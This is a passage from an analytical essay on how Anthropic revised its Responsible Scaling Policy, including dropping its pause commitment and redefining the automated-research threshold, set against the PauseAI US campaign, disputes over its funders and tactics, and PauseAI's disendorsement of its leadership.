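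He also thought that pausing alone would be a poor way to warn others of danger. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop when it could no longer show that a model was safe, which might be long before it could convince anyone else that the model was dangerous. People would think it was raising a false alarm, while its competitors would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money. He did not rule out a lone pause in other circumstances, and he wrote that he would not want Anthropic to proceed with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible.

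His account of the pressure on testers is a good reason to doubt the old policy, but it also supports the critics' original objection. If a company finds it hard to judge its own models honestly when the answer could cost it money, someone else should judge them. Version 3.0 makes it easier to be honest by removing the consequence of an unfavorable answer, but that also removes the protection the consequence was meant to provide.

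Zvi Mowshowitz replied on 1 April 2026 that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep the promise, and that it was much better to do so early than on the day it wanted to release a dangerous model. But people had relied on the promise, and he thought breaking it would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. He thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account.

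The two sides agreed on some of this. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Drake Thomas, an employee who preferred the new policy, said that the company and many of its staff, himself included, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement.

They disagreed more about how people should respond when a company revises a promise. Karnofsky wanted people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment was dishonourable. Mowshowitz answered that public anger was the only thing enforcing the commitments, so a company that asks people not to be angry is asking for its promises to go unenforced. He suggested that Anthropic say it "intends" to do things rather than that it is "committed" to them. He also promised to admit publicly that he was wrong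 if Anthropic ever took an extended pause that significantly hurt the company.

A smaller argument concerned whether Anthropic had made the change "quietly". The organisers of the March protest used the word in their announcement but deleted it after a reader pointed to Karnofsky's long public explanation. Another commenter defended the word, arguing that the news came out during Anthropic's dispute with the US government over military use of Claude, when the company was getting very good press. A third replied that the announcement came a few days before that dispute peaked, and offered to bet at five to one that the timing was not strategic.

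Anthropic officials discussed the change publicly with TIME, and Karnofsky called the move away from implied promises to pause the biggest change in the new version. But the official announcement never uses the word "pause". Anyone who read only the announcement would have to infer from a passage about separating company plans from industry recommendations that Anthropic had dropped its central promise.

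### Which two commitments did Anthropic drop?

Elmore writes that Anthropic has dropped its voluntary safety commitments "TWICE because they wanted to violate them." She does not say which two changes she means, but version 3.0 is almost certainly one. The change log in version 3.4 lists two changes from 2025 that could well be the other.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, version 2.1 | Anthropic would define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one | It would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards |
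| May 2025, version 2.2 | ASL-3 security excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders |
| February 2026, version 3.0 | Anthropic would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | It sets itself public goals, and promises to delay only in certain situations involving competitors |

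The May 2025 change fits her accusation better, because Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first had to meet it. Anthropic said it did so because few employees could steal a model, and because the main biological danger came from many people using an unguarded one, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. Karnofsky later said that some people at the company had understood ASL-3 to require protection even against sophisticated technical staff with authorised access. He thought this was unrealistic in the time available. So Anthropic probably removed a requirement it would have struggled to meet, but it kept the rest of ASL-3 and the central promise to pause.

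The March change matters for a pause because the old rule would have required Anthropic to define the next level of danger before reaching it. Without that rule, the company could build ASL-3 models while the conditions for a later pause remained vague.

"Twice" is defensible if Elmore means that Anthropic weakened its commitments at least twice, but it abandoned the promise not to proceed without adequate safeguards only once. Her claim about motive is closer to the truth for 2026 than for 2025. Karnofsky said that the old terms would probably have required a pause that he thought was a bad idea. He would say that Anthropic changed the policy to avoid violating it.

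### Whether the critics were right

Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the RSP, which helps to answer the charge that it broke a binding promise. But the critics had said all along that the company would use this right when the policy became too burdensome, and having reserved the right does not rebut that prediction.

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. In version 3.1, in April, it made clear that it might pause even when its promises about competitors did not require it to. Later that month, it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. A May revision dealt mainly with the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. In mid-November, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found nothing on Anthropic's policy page dated later than the August Risk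 Report.

The July version changed the threshold for automated AI research. A company crosses it if AI progress doubles in speed, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and automation seems likely to speed up progress further. Anthropic specified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. This is arguably reasonable, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it is also an example of a company redefining a limit as its models approach it.

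Anthropic's models may have met the new definition within a week of it taking effect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

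According to Karnofsky, declaring that a model had crossed a similar threshold under the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally. Under the new policy, Anthropic instead plans ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, and closer checks on its models' behaviour. Anthropic therefore removed its promise less than nine months before it might have had to keep it, which is close to what the critics predicted.

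Outside scrutiny has improved since 2023, when Anthropic alone judged its results. METR saw the private Risk Report and a lot of other internal data, and it could publish its disagreement, but Anthropic still controlled what the public could learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers go faster.

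If the critics thought RSPs would achieve nothing, they were less right. Anthropic says that the policy led it to develop better defences against weapons misuse and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the EU have since started to require companies to publish such frameworks. Karnofsky pointed out that campaigning for an immediate pause had not produced one either. Habryka replied that he would not have expected concrete results so soon, because political support takes time to build.

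On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This rationale is close to the reasoning behind the 2023 promise, and the pause supports Karnofsky's view that a company can hold back without having bound itself to do so. But a pause on general release does not stop Anthropic from training stronger models or using them for its own research, which is where the danger of automated AI research would arise. Mowshowitz's test was an extended and costly pause, and this one was only a few days old at the start of December.

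## How people in AI safety responded to the campaign

The campaign divides people in AI safety partly because many of them work at Anthropic, have invested in it or have friends there. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), announced that he was joining the company. In a long explanation of his decision, he acknowledged that the technology Anthropic and similar companies are building has a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. Elmore called him a "Sellout" and his explanation "grade A cope". A journalist who interviewed her around that time had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith, but wondered after hearing her reaction whether that was too forgiving.

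Whether Carlsmith's candour counts for or against him depends on one's view of Anthropic. Someone who believes the company reduces the danger would want it to hire people who take the danger seriously. Elmore thinks the work itself is wrong, and on that view someone who does it knowing the risk has less excuse.

Elmore (2025) wrote in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that the effective altruism community had been a kind of extended family to her, and that it had forced her to choose between it and doing the right thing. In another post, she said she would not be friends with anyone who worked for an AI lab, though they could still contact her to pass on information or get help leaving.

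### The argument over funders

Anthropic's early investors Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn are also among the AI safety movement's most influential donors, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In the discussion of PauseAI US's 2024 funding appeal, Elmore said this conflict of interest was why Tallinn let others choose the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. She suspected those people were more biased towards the industry than they realised.

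One commenter replied that Tallinn's reasons for delegating were mostly unrelated to his investments. Another presumed he kept a veto. A third, who had worked on climate change, compared the grantmakers to journalists who censor themselves without being told to, and wanted somebody to investigate. That kind of bias is plausible but hard to prove, and nobody in the discussion identified a grant the fund had refused because of Tallinn's investments.

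Elmore was blunter about Open Philanthropy. A comment under *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* said that Open Philanthropy would not fund PauseAI US "for political reasons". A year later she wrote that Open Philanthropy had lied to her in 2023 about why it would not explore a pause, and had done so to serve Anthropic's interests. She gave no evidence for this. A funder might also decline because it doubts that protests work or worries about its standing in Washington.

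In 2026 a commenter offered another explanation for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's decisions. The commenter said the fund had stopped funding all advocacy, along with anything resembling a call for violence, which it defined broadly enough to include jokes by fictional characters. If so, the rule also excluded PauseAI (international), and attacks on Anthropic may not have been the reason PauseAI US got no funding.

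The Inquirer reported that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump are also suspicious of these ties, and accuse the AI safety community of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Elmore thinks the community's closeness to the company leads to too little regulation, rather than too much as these groups believe.

### People who think the community is too friendly to the labs

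Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism had grown too close to AI companies and that humanists should take the lead instead. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and has helped Elmore run a protest, agrees with many of her moral judgements about people who build advanced AI. But he thinks she sometimes judges their characters without giving enough of her reasoning to persuade a neutral reader.

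Critics of this friendliness found a good example in the rally at Anthropic on the day of its stock market listing, though PauseAI US is not known to have organised the rally. In *The pro-Anthropic protest*, Tadepalli (2026) thought it was well attended and energetic but far too friendly to its target. Some signs made jokes that only insiders would understand, and one read, "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". One speaker finished with "shut it down!" and then took the microphone back to explain that this meant only recursive self-improvement. A protester named Hu told another writer, "we actually like these people". Tadepalli worried that reporters would see the event as a family squabble. Pho also saw a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures.

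Opinion in effective altruism is less favourable to the labs than Elmore's harsher posts suggest. In a survey of Effective Altruism Forum users, 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted some form of pause now, and 21% wanted one if a particular event happened or a threshold was reached. Only 5% wanted to accelerate. Elmore answers that younger and less involved readers like the idea of a pause, as most of the public does when someone explains it, but that the core community in the San Francisco Bay Area does not. Her defenders added that she was criticising people who think the labs may kill everyone and stay friendly with them anyway, which a survey about policy does not measure.

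Other readers thought the disagreement was more ordinary. One wrote that people had different estimates of how the public would receive a pause movement, how much good safety work the labs could do, and how likely a catastrophe was. Elmore replied that the disagreement was more fundamental, because effective altruists assumed that AI safety meant staying on good terms with the labs. In her view, people who try to change a company from within soon adopt its outlook and then help one another rationalise it.

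### Why not start with a less careful company?

People who accept much of Elmore's criticism still ask why anyone would protest at Anthropic before its more reckless rivals. Her main reply is that a campaign that spared Anthropic would help it win the race. She also has a practical reason for protesting at companies in general. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she said that journalists had found a conflict with Meta more interesting than a discussion of what governments should do, because the public could see who the characters were, so she planned to go to OpenAI next. This is a reason to target a company, but Meta or OpenAI would serve as well as Anthropic.

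A supporter of Guido Reichstadter's 2025 hunger strike made a stronger case for choosing Anthropic. The supporter agreed that Anthropic was the more safety-conscious company and that protesting elsewhere seemed more sensible at first, but said Anthropic's staff were more likely to care about a man starving at the entrance and to argue about it at work. Amodei had also spoken publicly about the risks, so he would look inconsistent if the company treated the striker badly. The supporter therefore saw Anthropic as a good target because it was more open to persuasion, whereas Elmore thinks its good reputation is part of the harm.

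### Chants and personal attacks

Marcus Abramovitch argued in a forum discussion that the protests were juvenile and made AI safety advocates look less serious. He preferred drafting laws, training researchers and lobbying for safety standards. He first said protesters had called Altman and Amodei evil. When challenged, he conceded that he might have misremembered, and cited a video in which protesters chanted "Anthropic sucks!" and called Amodei reckless. Ben West thought "reckless" was tame for a protest, and said he could imagine a successful movement for an international pause in which people chanted such things.

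Abramovitch also thought the case for a pause made sense only to people who considered extinction extremely likely. Elmore has said that her own estimate is lower than some of her supporters' and that she would still prioritize AI if the risk were lower or there were more time. In the same discussion, Matthew Barnett said that because he expects AI to bring large benefits, he would not accept a five-year delay to reduce existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, but he would seriously consider supporting PauseAI if the reduction were about 10 points. Greg Colbourn replied that no other industry could impose even a 1% chance of death on bystanders.

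Elmore has lost more goodwill through her harsh language towards individuals than through the chants. Tristan, a commenter on her 2025 post, said its tone pushed away undecided people. She accused him of threatening not to care about a problem because she had made him uncomfortable. Another commenter pointed out that Tristan had worked with Felix De Simone, her organising director, on a project arguing for grassroots outreach to Congress, and suggested that she was sometimes "shooting at the wrong targets". A donor who had given $30,000 to PauseAI objected to another of her posts for similar reasons.

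Elmore answers criticism of tone by saying that "there is no 'right' way to deliver this vital critique", because people who are doing wrong reject it. One reader supported her, saying that an antagonistic tone attracts people who care about AI risk but are tired of effective altruism's manners. PauseAI US has kept going without funding from the community's main funders. Its projected budget had risen to $440,000 by late 2025, and Elmore hoped to raise $1 million for 2026.

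### The narrower demand

Michaël Trazzi instead asks companies for a conditional pause. He made this demand of Google DeepMind in *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, then of Anthropic with Stop the AI Race. Protesters can make it without judging whether the people at these companies are good or bad, so it suits those who have friends there.

Elmore does not seem to have said whether she supports this demand. A conditional promise might be one of the milder measures she hopes her own demand will help, though she would probably object to letting companies decide when its conditions are met.

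### PauseAI's disendorsement of PauseAI US

In 2026 PauseAI (international) announced by email that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". It said it wanted to keep working with volunteers in the United States. People were debating the statement by early September.

Its stated reason was that "attacking people's character is not aligned with our fundamental commitment to nonviolence". It would criticise people's actions but did not want to vilify those it hoped to bring into talks. After the attacks on Sam Altman's home that year, PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* had already asked its community to be respectful and act in good faith.

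The dispute was about how Elmore treated individuals, and does not seem to have involved her choice of Anthropic as a target. Her treatment of AI company staff in general probably contributed. She had called for a "Nuremberg trial" of AI company employees, including safety researchers. One commenter thought this would make it impossible for those researchers to cooperate with pause campaigners, for example by publishing evidence the campaigners could show to politicians. Oliver Habryka, by contrast, supported criminal trials under existing law and did not think asking for a trial was a call for violence.

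Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field and a longtime advocate of halting AI development, said that in PauseAI's position he would be frantic to cut ties, though he did not endorse all of its reasoning. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence, because people need to judge one another's characters in order to cooperate. That is a fair objection to a blanket rule, but it does not make Elmore's particular judgements accurate. David Kasten, who works in AI safety, complained of harassment and said Elmore had compared him to a defender of slavery over a post he had meant as a joke. Another commenter, like Elmore, had read the post as friendly towards AI companies.

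PauseAI US does not appear to have issued a formal reply. Elmore has defended her approach, arguing that this is an emergency, that polite criticism is too easy to ignore, and that an angry confrontation may be the first step towards changing someone's mind. She also says that public callouts bring in donations and recruits.

### Do such protests work?

Elmore expects protest to help even without a treaty, by making a pause more thinkable and smaller demands look reasonable. She says many effective altruists treat PauseAI as "a Hail Mary instead of a strategy that works at all doses". When someone asked Shapira for an argument that harsh condemnation shifts opinion this way, he offered only a personal observation that people often do not think certain thoughts until someone else has voiced them. The questioner doubted that harsh condemnation had worked well for animal advocates.

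Some experimental evidence supports the second part of her theory, the radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same, and about another group in the same movement, whose aims and tactics varied. When the other group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Radical aims alone did not produce the effect.

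This is awkward for PauseAI US, which has ambitious aims but keeps to lawful tactics. Stop AI's blockades are closer to the tactics the experiments tested, though much milder than violence. The experiments did not test fierce personal criticism, so they do not show whether Elmore's language helps more moderate campaigners.

The radical flank effect also depends on people being able to tell the groups apart. One person hesitated to join PauseAI's British branch because they believed PauseAI endorsed Elmore's approach. Another blamed PauseAI for disrupting a talk by the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, then found out that Stop AI had done it. When groups have similar names, the radical one may damage the moderate one's reputation without making it look more reasonable by contrast. The disendorsement might therefore make the effect more likely, if enough people hear about it.

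The study also can't show what happens when activists attack the most moderate company in an industry, because it measured support for activist groups, not for the companies they oppose. People might conclude that if even Anthropic is unacceptable, the whole industry needs strict rules, which is what Elmore hopes. They might also conclude that no company could satisfy the protesters, and other companies might decide that caution brings them no benefit. Researchers could test the public's reaction by telling some people about a protest at Anthropic and others about the same protest at xAI, then asking both groups how strictly governments should regulate AI.

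Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* described opponents of AI as less cohesive than the climate movement, which agrees that it wants to slow and reverse warming. Opponents of AI include Hollywood writers, opponents of data centres and researchers worried about superintelligence. Elmore thinks a pause can unite them, because it would help with all their concerns. A critic writing as Matrice Jacobine feared that such a coalition would end up fighting over things like image generators, which have little to do with extinction. Jacobine also thought it was too early to copy the climate movement, since AI scientists had not reached a comparable consensus. Elmore replied that movements help create a consensus by acting as though the issue matters.

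There is no good evidence that protest has changed Anthropic's policy. The company did not respond to Reichstadter's hunger strike, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). A commenter under *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy* had predicted that the strike would neither force the company to act nor reach many people who were not already sympathetic. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the strike, so the prediction about its reach was probably too pessimistic.

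Amodei did not cite protests as a reason when he called for a slower pace in September 2026. Anthropic paused the release of new advanced models eleven days after the rally at its headquarters, during Elliot Callender's hunger strike, but gave safety as its reason.

Protest could still affect the company through its staff. An organiser of the DeepMind hunger strike wrote in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race* that employees there had supported the strike internally. No similar account has emerged from Anthropic. Jacob Coxon joined the November rally only after he resigned, and nothing suggests that earlier protests led him to leave.
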